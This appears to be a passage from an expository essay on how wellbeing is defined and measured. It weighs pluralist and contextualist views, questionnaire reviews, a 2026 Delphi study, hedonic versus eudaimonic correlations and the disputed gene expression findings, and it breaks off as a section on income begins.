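| Psychology | Being satisfied with your life, with frequent pleasant and infrequent unpleasant feelings | Comparing large numbers of people by their own reports |
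| Public health | Realising your abilities, coping with normal stresses, working productively and contributing to your community | Giving health services an aim beyond treating illness |
| Development studies | Achieving "functionings", the things a person manages to do and be | Comparing people when income and contentment are poor guides |
| Official statistics | How individuals, communities and the nation are doing, and how sustainable this is | Reporting on a country's progress alongside its GDP |

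The psychologists' definition is Diener's and the development economists' is Sen's. The third is the World Health Organization's 2001 definition of mental health, which Iasiello, Ali and colleagues (2024) quote in *What's the difference between measures of wellbeing, quality of life, resilience*. The last comes from Britain's Office for National Statistics. Like desire theorists, economists disagree about whether to count people's actual preferences or only informed ones. According to *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* (Fumagalli, 2022), some go further and count the preferences people would have if they knew everything, could think without limit and never lacked self-control.

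A fisherman may be healthy, cheerful and satisfied with his life while selling record catches because his village is overfishing. By the first three definitions, he is doing well. On Sen's, it may also matter whether he can read and take part in village politics, even if he has never wanted to. A statistician would add that the catches cannot last. None of these assessments is factually wrong, but this does not yet show that there are several kinds of wellbeing. A hedonist could say that the statistician has identified a cause of future wellbeing, not another kind of wellbeing.

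### The doctor, the development agency and the friend

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that the meaning of "wellbeing" itself depends on whose wellbeing is in question, who is asking and why. This view is known as contextualism.

Suppose a widowed farmer breaks her hip. Her doctor wants to know whether she is in pain and can walk. A development agency wants to know whether she has enough food, clean water and some control over her land. An old friend wants to know whether she is still lonely and has made up with her son. The doctor may truthfully say that she is doing well while the friend truthfully says that she is not.

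Mitchell and Alexandrova, in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, compare a palliative care nurse, who might ask how his patients feel, with an urban planner, who might look at people's access to parks and public services. The nurse would learn nothing useful about a retired patient by also assessing her wellbeing at work. Mitchell and Alexandrova accept that there are also general concepts of wellbeing, but think these suit only some purposes and are not superior to concepts specific to a context such as palliative care or urban planning.

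Pluralism goes further than an objective list theory. Fletcher's list has six goods, but together they make up a single kind of wellbeing, which is the same for the nurse's patients and the planner's citizens. Mitchell and Alexandrova think there is no single kind, only a thin shared idea of how someone is doing, which people fill in differently each time they use it.

### Against relying on one question

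Mitchell and Alexandrova are also worried about the growing use of life satisfaction as the only measure of wellbeing. Economists who study happiness usually estimate an equation of this form:

*W*<sub>it</sub> = α + β*x*<sub>it</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

Here *W* is the wellbeing that person *i* reports at time *t*, and *x* stands for facts about her, such as her income and whether she has a job. The coefficients β show how much wellbeing rises or falls with each fact, α is a constant, and ε covers measurement error and everything the researchers did not observe. The left side must be a single number, and life satisfaction is usually the easiest to get. Richard Layard and other economists took this approach in a 2018 book, *The Origins of Happiness*, and some of them later used it to weigh the costs and benefits of ending Britain's Covid lockdown.

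Layard told a conference in 2019 that a government cannot have coherent policies without "a single concept against which you're judging everything". He and his colleagues also defend life satisfaction as a democratic measure, since people apply their own values instead of a researcher's. Mitchell and Alexandrova reply that it is democratic only in a thin sense, because participants cannot discuss what wellbeing means to them or object that a life, unlike a product, is not the kind of thing to be satisfied with.

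The equation can also leave out a lot. If it shows that unemployed people are less satisfied, it doesn't show whether they miss the money, the company or the respect. Long interviews might reveal which of these they miss.

Pluralists' most convincing argument is that if everyone used the same question, researchers would be much less likely to find its flaws, because they check questionnaires mainly against one another.

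This is a good reason to keep several measures, but not a reason to believe in several kinds of wellbeing. A doctor takes a patient's temperature and tests her blood to find out about one infection. A hedonist could likewise ask about satisfaction, loneliness and sleep, and treat all the answers as evidence of how people feel. Layard also has a point that an official with three measures that disagree still has to decide how much weight to give each one. A pluralist can reply that using only life satisfaction also sets weights, since it gives everything else a weight of zero.

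### Whether wellbeing itself varies

The nurse and the planner may differ only about what causes wellbeing. Pain relief helps a dying patient a great deal and a sports field does almost nothing for them, but that would be true even if everyone's wellbeing consisted of pleasure.

Fletcher (2019), in *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, offers another explanation, that people in different contexts are interested in different aspects of the same thing. This fits the farmer well. Her doctor is talking about her recovery and her friend about her relationships. If someone asked the doctor whether she was doing well overall, he would probably say he didn't know, which would be odd if he had just applied his own complete concept of wellbeing.

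Contextualists also point out that the standard for doing well changes. A nurse may say a dying man is doing well, though nobody would say so of a normally healthy man in the same condition. But a changing standard does not mean that there is more than one kind of wellbeing, just as there are not two kinds of height because a tall jockey may be a short basketball player. Some of the disagreement may only be about the word. Hawkins (2019) notes that academics use "well-being" both for one aspect of what is good for a person and as the name of the whole subject.

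Mitchell and Alexandrova reply that a list theorist has to say what friendship or health amounts to for a dying patient, and separately for a city's residents. They think that once she has done this, her view differs little from theirs. They may be right, but then she has little reason to give up her view.

Pluralism is harder to apply when someone has to compare people in different contexts. Suppose a minister can pay for either more palliative nurses or more parks. If patients and citizens have different kinds of wellbeing, he cannot ask which option would produce more of it. Mitchell and Alexandrova could say that a general concept is appropriate for purposes like this. But that concept would have to specify how much a night without pain is worth compared with an afternoon in the park, which is the question that the general theories try to answer.

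Fumagalli raises a related problem about people who have adapted to oppression and say that freedom does not benefit them. To argue that they are mistaken, a researcher needs a notion of wellbeing that applies both in and beyond their circumstances. He also objects that contextualists have no clear way to limit the number of concepts. Alexandrova agrees that "left foot in November well-being" would be absurd, but does not give a detailed test for telling absurd concepts from useful ones. Gavran Miloš (2026), in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, also rejects her pluralism and proposes an alternative based on the capability approach.

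### Dividing the work

Fumagalli proposes that philosophers should provide general theories of wellbeing and scientists should develop measures based on them. Critics of earlier versions of this proposal objected that scientists would wait forever, since philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years. He therefore makes three changes: philosophers' theories have to be relevant to the research scientists actually do, definitions and measures should fit the best evidence as well as the best theories, and researchers may sometimes use more than one theory.

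He thinks the disagreement matters less than it seems. Hedonists value health because it makes people feel better, while preference theorists value it because people want it. Both could support a vaccination campaign without settling who is right.

Alexandrova writes that wellbeing may have to be "made measurable even if it was not initially". Fumagalli replies that convenience can affect which measure researchers choose, but not what wellbeing is. For example, it is easier to find out what people want than what they would want if they were better informed, but this does not make their actual wants a better account of what is good for them. He is surely right, since otherwise a better questionnaire would change what wellbeing is.

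The proposal helps least when different definitions lead to different conclusions. For example, theories that value pleasure and theories that value achievement disagree about whether a course in wanting less was good for the dissatisfied genius. Fumagalli accepts that trade-offs like this are difficult and rightly says that every other approach has the same difficulty, but someone still has to choose between the theories in such cases.

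### Ninety-nine questionnaires

Other researchers have tried to find out how much agreement already exists. In *Review of 99 self-report measures for assessing well-being in adults*, Linton, Dieppe and Medina-Lara (2016) searched six databases, followed up references and consulted experts to find English-language questionnaires for adults in general. They excluded questionnaires for a particular disease or situation.

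The 99 questionnaires that Linton and colleagues kept ranged in length from 1 question to 317. Together they covered 196 dimensions, meaning separate things the developers were trying to measure, and 136 of these appeared in only one questionnaire. Linton and colleagues sorted the dimensions into six themes: mental wellbeing, social wellbeing, physical wellbeing, spiritual wellbeing, activities and functioning, and personal circumstances. Many developers did not say which theory they had used. Those who did most often cited Diener or the World Health Organization's description of health as complete "physical, mental and social well-being". Defining health as wellbeing makes the two hard to separate, and many of the questionnaires looked much like general health questionnaires.

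The figure of 196 probably exaggerates the disagreement. Iasiello and colleagues point out that "energy level" and "vitality" are unlikely to be distinct. Their own review, which also covered quality of life, resilience and coping, found 155 questionnaires with 410 dimensions, which they reduced to 21 themes.

The psychologist Todd Kashdan, a co-author of that review, jokes in *Our Solution to Managing an Absurd 196 Dimensions of Well-Being* that cardiologists do not have 196 definitions of blood pressure. The comparison is a little unfair, because blood pressure is only one of many measurements a cardiologist takes to assess the health of someone's heart.

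Linton and colleagues suggest using "well-being" as an umbrella term and being precise about its dimensions. This would make studies easier to read, but it would not show which dimensions are good in themselves. They note that developers of wellbeing measures rarely said whether a dimension was a determinant of wellbeing, a state of being well or a consequence of it.

### Nineteen dimensions

In April 2026 a team led by Matthew Iasiello published *A Delphi consensus study on the dimensions of positive mental health* in *Nature Mental Health*. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, until they agree or the rounds run out. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists identify 19 core dimensions of positive mental health*, the panel had 122 academics from 26 countries and 11 disciplines, including psychiatry, economics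 and philosophy. They had nearly twenty years' experience on average. Only about a tenth of the academics the team invited took part.

There were three rounds:

1. The experts rated 26 possible dimensions, drawn from earlier reviews, on a four-point scale from irrelevant to essential. They could also suggest others. A dimension needed 75 per cent agreement to get in.
2. They rated the new suggestions and reconsidered the dimensions on which they had not yet agreed.
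3. They rated each accepted dimension from 0, if it mainly drives positive mental health, to 100, if it mainly results from it.

Nineteen dimensions passed, six of them with more than 90 per cent agreement: meaning and purpose, life satisfaction, self-acceptance, connection with others, autonomy and happiness. The other thirteen include calmness, competence, fun and a sense of belonging. The table shows some of the results.

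| Candidate | Agreement | Driver (0) or outcome (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Over 90% | About 74 |
| Life satisfaction | Over 90% | About 72 |
| Autonomy | Over 90% | About 29 |
| Sense of safety | At least 75% | About 32 |
| Physical health | 62.8% | – |
| Personal circumstances | 62.5% | – |
| Avoidance coping (trying to ignore stress) | About 20% | – |

The University of York's *Study redefines positive mental wellbeing* (2026) reports that income, housing and physical health are drivers of wellbeing rather than defining features, and Kashdan, who co-wrote the study, says that this was the experts' view. The figures do not really show this. More than three fifths of the panel supported including physical health, and the experts rated whether something was a driver or an outcome only for the dimensions already accepted. If being a driver were a reason to exclude something, autonomy,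 which was rated as mainly a driver, should have been left off the list too.

The experts apparently found it hard to separate what positive mental health consists of from what causes it. Iasiello told Dolan that most of the nineteen dimensions could be either, depending on the research question. A dimension can be both, but the panel would have needed two questions to say so, one about whether autonomy, for example, is part of positive mental health and another about what it leads to.

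The results also depend on the 75 per cent threshold, and nothing about wellbeing justifies that particular figure. At 60 per cent, the list would have included both physical health and personal circumstances, and at 90 per cent it would have had six items.

Agreement among experts can still be useful. If researchers measure the same nineteen things under the same names, they can compare results, and a health department can see what a programme changed. *What are the dimensions of positive mental health?* (2025), a summary of the project's earlier report for the government of Victoria, Australia, notes that a programme might help people grow without changing their overall wellbeing score.

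But agreement cannot show that the list is correct. A trial can prove doctors wrong about a treatment they agree on, but no trial could show that fun is not good in itself. The experts also started from dimensions in existing questionnaires, so their agreement partly reflects what their profession already measures. Surveys of the public do not settle the matter either. *Measuring well-being*, from the same project, tested questions on 837 American and Australian adults and distinguished 26 dimensions. This shows that people answer questions about, say, calmness and vitality differently, but not that both are part of wellbeing.

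The study's subject was also narrower than wellbeing. MLO's *Six essentials of positive mental health* quotes its definition of positive mental health as "a personal and subjective experience" in which people are content, feel good, function well and view themselves favourably. Someone who thinks physical health is part of wellbeing can accept this definition, because healthy kidneys, for example, may be good for you without being part of your mental health.

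A different panel might have produced a different list. *Conceptualising good mental health for people with intellectual disabilities* (2025) describes a Delphi study whose 60 participants included 23 people with intellectual disabilities, whom the researchers counted as experts. The factors this panel considered important included adequate support, which a professor with a secure job may be less likely to think of.

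### Harmony, family and security

About 84 per cent of the 2026 panel were white, and most lived in Western countries. Iasiello says the list "almost certainly carries a Western view of well-being", and that the Japanese idea of *ikigai*, roughly a reason for living, may not fit it neatly. Lindert, Bain and colleagues had already found, in *Well-being measurement and the WHO health policy Health 2010* (2015), that developers of wellbeing questionnaires seldom reported testing them for cultural sensitivity.

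Harmony is an example of what a Western list might miss. In *Pancultural Explanations for Life Satisfaction* (1997), the psychologists Virginia Kwan, Michael Bond and Theodore Singelis compared students in Hong Kong and the United States. Students who had harmonious relationships tended to be more satisfied with their lives in both places, but harmony mattered more, relative to self-esteem, in Hong Kong than in the United States. Harmony is not one of the nineteen dimensions. It appears in the questionnaire for those dimensions only under calmness, in the statement "I felt a sense of harmony in my life", which is about one person's feelings, not how a family gets on.

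People outside East Asia also care about harmony. For *Lay Definitions of Happiness Across Nations* (2016), Antonella Delle Fave and colleagues asked roughly 2,800 adults in twelve countries, none of them in East Asia, what happiness meant to them. Inner harmony was the most common answer about states of mind, and family and other relationships were prominent in answers about the rest of life.

In *Family Well-Being Is Valued More Than Personal Well-Being*, Kuba Krys and colleagues found that people put their family's wellbeing above their own. This finding is hard to interpret. A mother who gives up sleep and money for her children may care more about their wellbeing than her own, but that does not make their wellbeing part of hers. She may be making a sacrifice, as Angela did when she put off her retirement.

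Even in a rich Western country, people may not share the experts' priorities. Dahlen and Thorbjørnsen (2022), in *Individuals' Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life*, asked 707 Swedes to rate the importance of various things to their lives from 1 to 10. Welfare, which the researchers described in terms such as economic security and the capability for good health, averaged 8.24. A happy and comfortable life averaged 7.68, a meaningful one 7.36, and an eventful and interesting one 6.46. The participants responded to Facebook advertisements, so they may not be typical Swedes. They may also have valued security only as a means, since they were not asked why it was important.

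Cultural differences do not by themselves favour pluralism, because some single definitions allow for them. A desire theorist expects people who want different things to benefit from different things, and a student in Hong Kong answering a life satisfaction question can give harmony as much weight as she likes. The differences are harder to reconcile with fixed lists such as Ryff's, on which being influenced by people with strong opinions lowers a person's autonomy score, even though some families consider such deference good manners.

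One alternative is to start without a definition. Mitchell and Alexandrova describe how anthropologists work out what a good life means to the people they study by living among them and talking to them at length. This avoids imposing an outsider's list of what makes a life good, but it is difficult to compare what matters in one village with what matters in another.

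## Do hedonic and eudaimonic scales measure different things?

The choice of definition would matter less in practice if the same people scored high on every questionnaire. Psychologists have mostly tested this by comparing hedonic scales, which cover feelings and often life satisfaction, with eudaimonic scales such as Ryff's. They agree that people who score high on one kind tend to score high on the other, but disagree about whether the remaining differences are worth measuring.

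### The argument of 2008

In 2008 Kashdan, Biswas-Diener and King argued that the distinction between hedonic and eudaimonic happiness comes from philosophy and does not translate well to science. They complained that psychologists defined eudaimonia unclearly and measured it inconsistently. They also thought the evidence showed a large overlap between the two. For example, a sense of purpose may put people in a good mood, and a good mood may help them find a purpose. If the two work together, researchers who treat them as separate types of happiness may misunderstand both.

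The complaint about definitions was fair, and Martela and Sheldon later strengthened it by counting 63 supposed elements of eudaimonia. But poor definitions do not show that there is only one kind of wellbeing. Questionnaires on autonomy, purpose and growth might measure three things that differ from each other and from happiness.

Waterman replied that the overlap is to be expected on his definition of eudaimonia. He thinks people nearly always enjoy realising their potential, but also enjoy many things that have nothing to do with it, such as lying on a beach. Enjoyment and eudaimonia should therefore often go together without being the same. In his earlier research, people rated activities that were important to them, and those who enjoyed an activity usually also felt that it expressed who they were. But challenging activities scored relatively high on self-expression, and relaxing ones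 on enjoyment.

Waterman's theory has more difficulty explaining people like the dissatisfied genius, who has achieved a great deal but enjoys little of it. Surveys can show how common such people are.

### How closely the scores agree

In 2016 David Disabato, Kashdan and three colleagues compared Diener's and Ryff's concepts of wellbeing in an international sample of 7,617 adults. The factor they inferred from answers to the hedonic questions correlated at 0.96 with the one they inferred from answers to the eudaimonic questions. Results were similar in all seven world regions they examined. They concluded that a single factor described the answers better than two, although eudaimonia seemed to include some purposeful pursuit of goals that the hedonic questions missed.

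Other factor studies found lower correlations. Baselmans and Bartels (2018), in *A genetic perspective on the relationship between eudaimonic –and hedonic well-being*, cite figures from 0.81 to 0.92, and one of 0.60 from a less restrictive method. The usual method allows each question to reflect only one factor, but some questions reflect two. For example, the self-acceptance questions in Ryff's scale come close to asking about life satisfaction. If the model doesn't allow for this, it can fit the data only by raising the estimated correlation between the two factors.

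Margolis and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing scales that match philosophers' definitions more closely. Their eudaimonia scale has five statements, mostly about what people have achieved and how they live, and their hedonic scale covers only affect. They surveyed three samples of 504, 303 and 406 people online, mostly in Britain and the United States. The table shows the average correlations after correcting for random error. (Desire fulfilment and Ryff's scale were each in only two of the three surveys.)

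| | Affect | Life satisfaction | Desire fulfilment | Eudaimonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.79 | – | – | – |
| Desire fulfilment | 0.71 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Eudaimonia | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | – |
| Wealth, beauty, sex and status | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Ryff's scale | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Affect and eudaimonia correlate at 0.62 here, far below the 0.96 of the 2016 study. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of scales. Ryff's scale correlates strongly with the new eudaimonia scale (0.89), but it correlates more strongly with affect than the new scale does. Margolis and colleagues point out that some of the statements in Ryff's scale seem to measure unpleasant feelings, such as "The demands of everyday life often get me down". The 2016 study also counted life satisfaction as hedonic, and life satisfaction correlates more strongly with eudaimonia than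 affect does.

The table also casts doubt on the usual division between hedonic and eudaimonic scales. Psychologists call life satisfaction hedonic, along with affect, but it correlates more strongly with Ryff's scale (0.85) than with affect (0.79). If 0.85 is too high to justify two separate concepts, there is little reason to think that hedonic and eudaimonic are the right two groups.

### What a high correlation leaves open

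A correlation of 0.62 sounds high, but it leaves room for many people to do well on one scale and badly on the other. If both sets of scores follow the usual bell curve, the share of people who are above the median on one scale and below it on the other is

share = arccos(*r*) ÷ π

where *r* is the correlation and arccos gives an angle in radians. If two scales were unrelated, the share would be 50 per cent. At 0.62 it is about 29 per cent, at 0.89 about 15 per cent, and at 0.96 about 9 per cent. An evaluator who sorted people into a better-off and a worse-off half would therefore put almost three in ten of them in different halves depending on whether she measured affect or eudaimonia.

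Many of these people are close to the middle on both scales, so the difference may not matter much for them. At the same correlation, only about 2 per cent of people are in the top quarter on one scale and the bottom quarter on the other. Scores that diverge as sharply as the genius's are therefore rare, but about a million people would have them in a country of fifty million adults.

Two scales can also correlate strongly with each other and have quite different correlations with something else. Suppose the first two correlate at *a*, and one of them correlates with a third measure at *b*. The correlation between the other scale and the third measure can then be anything between

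*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

For example, if affect correlated at 0.9 with eudaimonia and at 0.12 with some personality trait, the trait's correlation with eudaimonia could be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.54, and a researcher who had measured only affect could not tell where in that range it fell.

Margolis and colleagues found a difference of this kind. Open-mindedness, which covers curiosity, imagination and interest in art, correlated at 0.12 with affect but at 0.45 with eudaimonia. Someone who studied only people's feelings would conclude that open-minded people are hardly better off than others. The tendency to feel anxious, sad or irritable correlated more strongly with affect (−0.79) than with eudaimonia (−0.47).

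Some of the difference in open-mindedness may arise because the open-mindedness and eudaimonia scales both ask about creativity. Creative imagination was the part of open-mindedness most strongly correlated with eudaimonia (0.57), and one of the five eudaimonia statements is about having realised one's creative or intellectual potential. But Ryff's scale has no questions about creative achievement and still correlated at 0.36 with open-mindedness, so the overlap in wording probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

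The habit of answering favourably whatever the question has the opposite effect, making different scales look more alike. To detect it, Margolis and colleagues used statements such as "I always know why I like things", which few people could honestly agree with. Scores for this habit correlated at 0.49 with affect and 0.48 with eudaimonia. Removing everything that the two scales share with it gives

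(0.62 − 0.49 × 0.48) ÷ √((1 − 0.49²)(1 − 0.48²)) ≈ 0.50

This probably removes too much. Another of the statements was "I am very confident of my judgments", and people whose lives are going well may have good reason to be confident. The true correlation may therefore be between 0.50 and 0.62, if favourable answers are the only problem.

### One general factor

The high correlations have led some psychologists to propose that there is a single general wellbeing. Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025), in *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*, call it "h", by analogy with "g", the general factor in intelligence research. They define it as "the experience of personally valued fulfillment within one's life" and put it at the top of a hierarchy with four levels:

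1. General wellbeing.
2. "Lenses", such as subjective, psychological and social wellbeing.
3. Content areas, such as affect, meaning-making and relationships.
4. Specific characteristics, such as life satisfaction, purpose and self-esteem.

Disabato and colleagues' main evidence is that a single factor described people's answers reasonably well in six earlier samples, including patients, students and the 7,617 people from the 2016 study. The single-factor models scored between 0.88 and 0.98 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. When researchers used several factors instead, the factors correlated with one another at between 0.62 and 0.98. Disabato and colleagues take this whole range as support for grouping the factors together, which is convincing for a correlation of 0.98 but much less so for one of 0.62.

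They do not want everyone to measure only "h". A researcher who wants to know whether wellbeing predicts physical health might use a general score, while one interested in purpose should measure purpose. They also warn that most of the evidence comes from rich Western countries.

Margolis and colleagues also found a dominant factor, which accounted for roughly 70 per cent of the variation in their five types of wellbeing. They reconcile this factor with the differences between the types by using a bifactor model, which divides the answer to each question into a part common to all the questions, a part common only to similar ones, and a remainder. A positive answer about meaning may partly reflect general wellbeing and partly something specific to meaning. Open-mindedness could then be linked to the specific part of eudaimonia without being linked to general wellbeing.

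The same model can make hedonic wellbeing look unified. In *The Unity of Well-Being*, Kaufman, Horton and colleagues (2022) applied it to 2,000 American adults' answers to 24 questions about their feelings, happiness, life satisfaction, and satisfaction with areas of life such as work and family. They found one strong general factor and concluded that researchers can combine all the answers into a single score. But none of the five sets of questions was eudaimonic, so the study did not test whether meaning and growth belong in the same score.

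A general factor can reflect distinct things that tend to occur together, rather than a single underlying trait. Rich people tend to be healthier and better educated, so a statistician would find one factor behind income, health and education, though the three are not the same. The parts of wellbeing may also occur together because they support one another. Someone with close friends may have more energy for her work, do it better and come to find it more meaningful. This would explain the correlations even if hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing are distinct.

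The correlations also don't show that general wellbeing is "personally valued fulfillment". That definition is closer to a desire theory or a life satisfaction theory than to hedonism. A hedonist could interpret the same data as showing that the general factor is pleasure, with its usual causes and effects.

### Shared genes

Baselmans and Bartels looked for overlap between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing in people's genes, not just in their answers. They used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They measured eudaimonic wellbeing by one question, which asked about 108,000 people how meaningful they felt their lives were, and hedonic wellbeing by asking about 222,000 people how happy they were in general. They then tested which common genetic variants were more frequent among people who gave higher answers.

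The answers to the two questions correlated at 0.53. The genetic correlation, which measures how much the same genetic variants are associated with higher answers to both, was 0.78. Baselmans and Bartels conclude that the two kinds of wellbeing share much of their genetic basis, and that differences in people's environments partly explain why the two differ.

That may be right, but random error in people's answers could also explain part of the gap between 0.53 and 0.78. This error lowers the correlation between the answers but has little effect on the genetic correlation, because it is unrelated to genes.

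The Biobank had asked about general happiness in two separate questionnaires, and the genetic correlation between those answers was 0.99. If happiness and meaning were the same thing, we would expect the genetic correlation between them to be close to that, but it was 0.78. Happiness had a higher genetic correlation, 0.84, with job satisfaction, and being happy is clearly not the same as liking one's job. Baselmans and Bartels think the results fit two closely related factors better than one.

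The common genetic variants measured explained only about 6 per cent of the differences in people's answers to each question. Some of those variants may affect how favourably people describe themselves, which would raise the genetic correlation as it does the ordinary one. Meaning is also only one part of eudaimonia, and a question about autonomy or personal growth might have given a different result.

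### The gene expression dispute

A separate line of research concerns gene expression, meaning how active a person's genes are, which changes with circumstances. In people under prolonged stress, immune cells tend to increase the activity of genes that promote inflammation and reduce the activity of genes involved in fighting viruses and making antibodies. If the increase in inflammatory gene activity lasts, it may contribute to heart disease and other illnesses.

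Fredrickson, Grewen and colleagues (2013), in *A functional genomic perspective on human well-being*, reported that the two kinds of wellbeing are associated with opposite versions of this pattern. They took blood from 80 healthy adults in North Carolina and gave them a 14-item questionnaire based on Corey Keyes's work. Three questions were hedonic, and the other eleven covered psychological and social wellbeing. For each of 53 genes, the researchers estimated how its activity varied with each score, holding constant the other score, age, weight, smoking and several other factors. They then averaged the results, reversing the sign for the antiviral and antibody genes so that a positive number always meant a shift towards the stress pattern.

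The stress pattern was stronger in people with higher hedonic scores and weaker in people with higher eudaimonic scores. Yet the two scores correlated at 0.79 and were almost equally strongly linked to fewer symptoms of depression. Fredrickson and colleagues suggested that the human genome may be more sensitive to different kinds of wellbeing than people's conscious feelings are.

This would be striking evidence for the distinction. The publicity also made it sound like a moral lesson. UCLA Health's press release *Be happy* associated hedonic wellbeing with "consummatory self-gratification (think most celebrities)". But the hedonic questions were about pleasant emotions and satisfaction with life, so a nurse who loved her work and her family could have got the highest possible score.

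Coyne (2013), in *Highly correlated hedonic and eudaimonic well-being thwart genomic analysis*, objected that the two scores were too closely correlated for the analysis to work. Brown, MacDonald and colleagues (2014), a group that included Coyne, reanalysed the data in *A critical reanalysis of the relationship between genomics and well-being* and could not find the supposed hedonic and eudaimonic factors in the participants' answers. They then repeated the gene analysis for all 8,191 ways of splitting the 14 questions into two groups. Both groups had statistically significant links with gene activity in 69.2 per cent of the splits, whereas the researchers expected about 0.25 per cent if the method were sound. They also replaced people's answers with random numbers and still got a very large number of significant results.

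Cole and Fredrickson (2014), in *Errors in the Brown et al. critical reanalysis*, replied that this was not a valid way to estimate how often the method goes wrong. They have a point, because the splits are not independent tests. Many differ by only one or two questions, so a single real effect or fluke could show up in thousands of them. Cole and Fredrickson also reported repeating the study with 122 new participants and finding effects of similar size in the same directions.

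But the original method had a serious flaw. The test treated the 53 genes' results as independent evidence, even though genes that respond to the same signals become more or less active together. This is like polling 53 members of one family and treating them as a random sample of voters.

In *Psychological Well-Being and the Human Conserved Transcriptional Response to Adversity*, Fredrickson, Grewen and colleagues (2015) switched to a model that allows for correlations between genes. Among the 122 new participants, higher eudaimonic scores went with less of the stress pattern, while hedonic scores had no clear link with it. The result was similar when they added the original participants, for a total of 198. In a third sample of 107 adults in Vancouver, people with higher total scores on Ryff's scale also showed less of the stress pattern.

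The Vancouver sample had no hedonic measure, so we can't use it to test whether eudaimonic wellbeing differs from hedonic wellbeing. The results for Ryff's six dimensions are also hard to explain. Personal growth, which Ryff considers one of the two most eudaimonic dimensions, had no clear link with gene activity when analysed alone. After adjustment for the other five dimensions, higher growth scores were associated with more of the stress pattern.

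Brown, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) noticed in *More Questions than Answers* that the 2015 paper did not report the new model's results for the original participants alone. When they ran the model on those participants, they found a strong link between hedonic scores and the stress pattern and no clear link for eudaimonic scores, the reverse of the result in the new sample. They also observed that the hypothesis had changed between 2013, when the two kinds of wellbeing had opposite effects, and 2015, when only one seemed to have any effect.

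Brown and colleagues also found that the original results depended heavily on two participants. One had the value 4 for a variable that should have been 0 or 1. Correcting this cut the estimated hedonic effect, which is the difference in gene activity between people with very high and very low scores, from 8.0 to 3.6 per cent. The other was a man who had given the highest or lowest possible answer to every question. Without him, the hedonic effect changed from +3.6 to −8.8 per cent and the eudaimonic effect from −7.3 to +5.3 per cent, which might have led the researchers to the opposite conclusion about which kind of wellbeing is linked to healthier gene activity.

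### What survives of the gene findings

Jeffrey Walker, a biologist who had not taken part in the earlier exchanges, reanalysed both datasets. In *Monte Carlo simulation of OLS and linear mixed model inference*, Walker (2016) simulated data in which wellbeing had no effect on gene activity. The 2015 model still gave a significant result about 28 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for a sound test. The table compares the 2015 model's results with those of a simpler method that passed this check. Positive numbers mean more of the stress pattern.

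| Participants | Hedonic, 2015 model | Eudaimonic, 2015 model | Hedonic, simpler method | Eudaimonic, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (76 with complete data) | 0.54* | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| New (122) | 0.09 | −0.51* | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| Both (198) | 0.07 | −0.12* | 0.05 | −0.06 |

*Statistically significant according to the 2015 model.

The simpler method gives consistent but tiny effects. Most of the tests Walker tried could not distinguish any of them from zero, but two gave weak evidence for the eudaimonic effect in the combined sample.

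The opposite signs look like a replication, since they appear in both samples, but Walker shows that chance tends to produce them when two scores are highly correlated. With standardised scores and no other variables, the estimated effect of each score while holding the other constant is

hedonic effect = (*h* − *re*) ÷ (1 − *r*²)

eudaimonic effect = (*e* − *rh*) ÷ (1 − *r*²)

Here *h* and *e* are the correlations of the hedonic and eudaimonic scores with gene activity, and *r* is the correlation between the two scores. Suppose *r* is 0.79, as in the 2013 study, *h* is 0, and *e* is −0.05, which could easily arise by chance among 80 people. The formulas then give a hedonic effect of about +0.11 and a eudaimonic effect of about −0.13. They turn one trivial correlation into two opposite effects because the estimates depend on the few people whose two scores differ.

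There is therefore little support for the claim that pleasure and purpose have opposite effects on people's genes. Eudaimonic wellbeing may have a small favourable link with gene activity, but these studies were too small to show it. If the true effect is about −0.06, the estimate from the simpler method, a study would need roughly 700 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The claim's failure is not evidence that the two kinds of wellbeing are the same, because they could easily differ without affecting these particular genes differently.

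### Evidence that would settle the question

Nearly all studies comparing the two kinds of wellbeing rely on what people say about themselves. Researchers could test the difference better by also prompting people at random times to record how they feel, and asking each person's friends how far that person has developed their abilities. If affect and eudaimonia are different, people's ratings of their own eudaimonia should correlate more strongly with their friends' ratings than with their recorded feelings. If the correlation with friends' ratings is no higher, people's answers to the eudaimonic questions probably reflect little more than their mood.

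Some evidence from outside observers supports Kashdan's side. Margolis and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which happiness and scores on Ryff's scale had very similar correlations with people's reputations, clinicians' judgments of their personalities and how they behaved around others. But some of Ryff's questions ask about satisfaction and unpleasant feelings, so a scale without such questions would provide a fairer test.

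Experiments could show whether one kind of wellbeing can change without the other. For example, researchers could randomly assign people who apply to volunteer at a hospice either to start straight away or to wait a year. If the volunteers came to find their lives more meaningful but felt no better from day to day, a single general score would hide the difference. One such result might be due to chance or to something particular about hospices. But if it recurred with other activities, in studies large enough to detect small effects and with scales chosen in advance, it would be hard to maintain that the scales measure the same thing. If feelings and meaning always rose and fell together, evaluators could save money by asking about only one of them.

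## Income, children and meaning: findings that change with the measure

Feelings, life satisfaction and meaning do not always rise and fall together. When researchers have asked whether money or children make people better off, the answer has often depended on which of the three they measured.

### The $75,000 plateau

In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. People rated their lives on the Cantril ladder and answered yes-or-no questions about what they had felt for much of the previous day. Kahneman and Deaton averaged happiness, enjoyment and frequent smiling into a score for good feelings, and worry and sadness into a score for bad feelings. They looked at stress separately.

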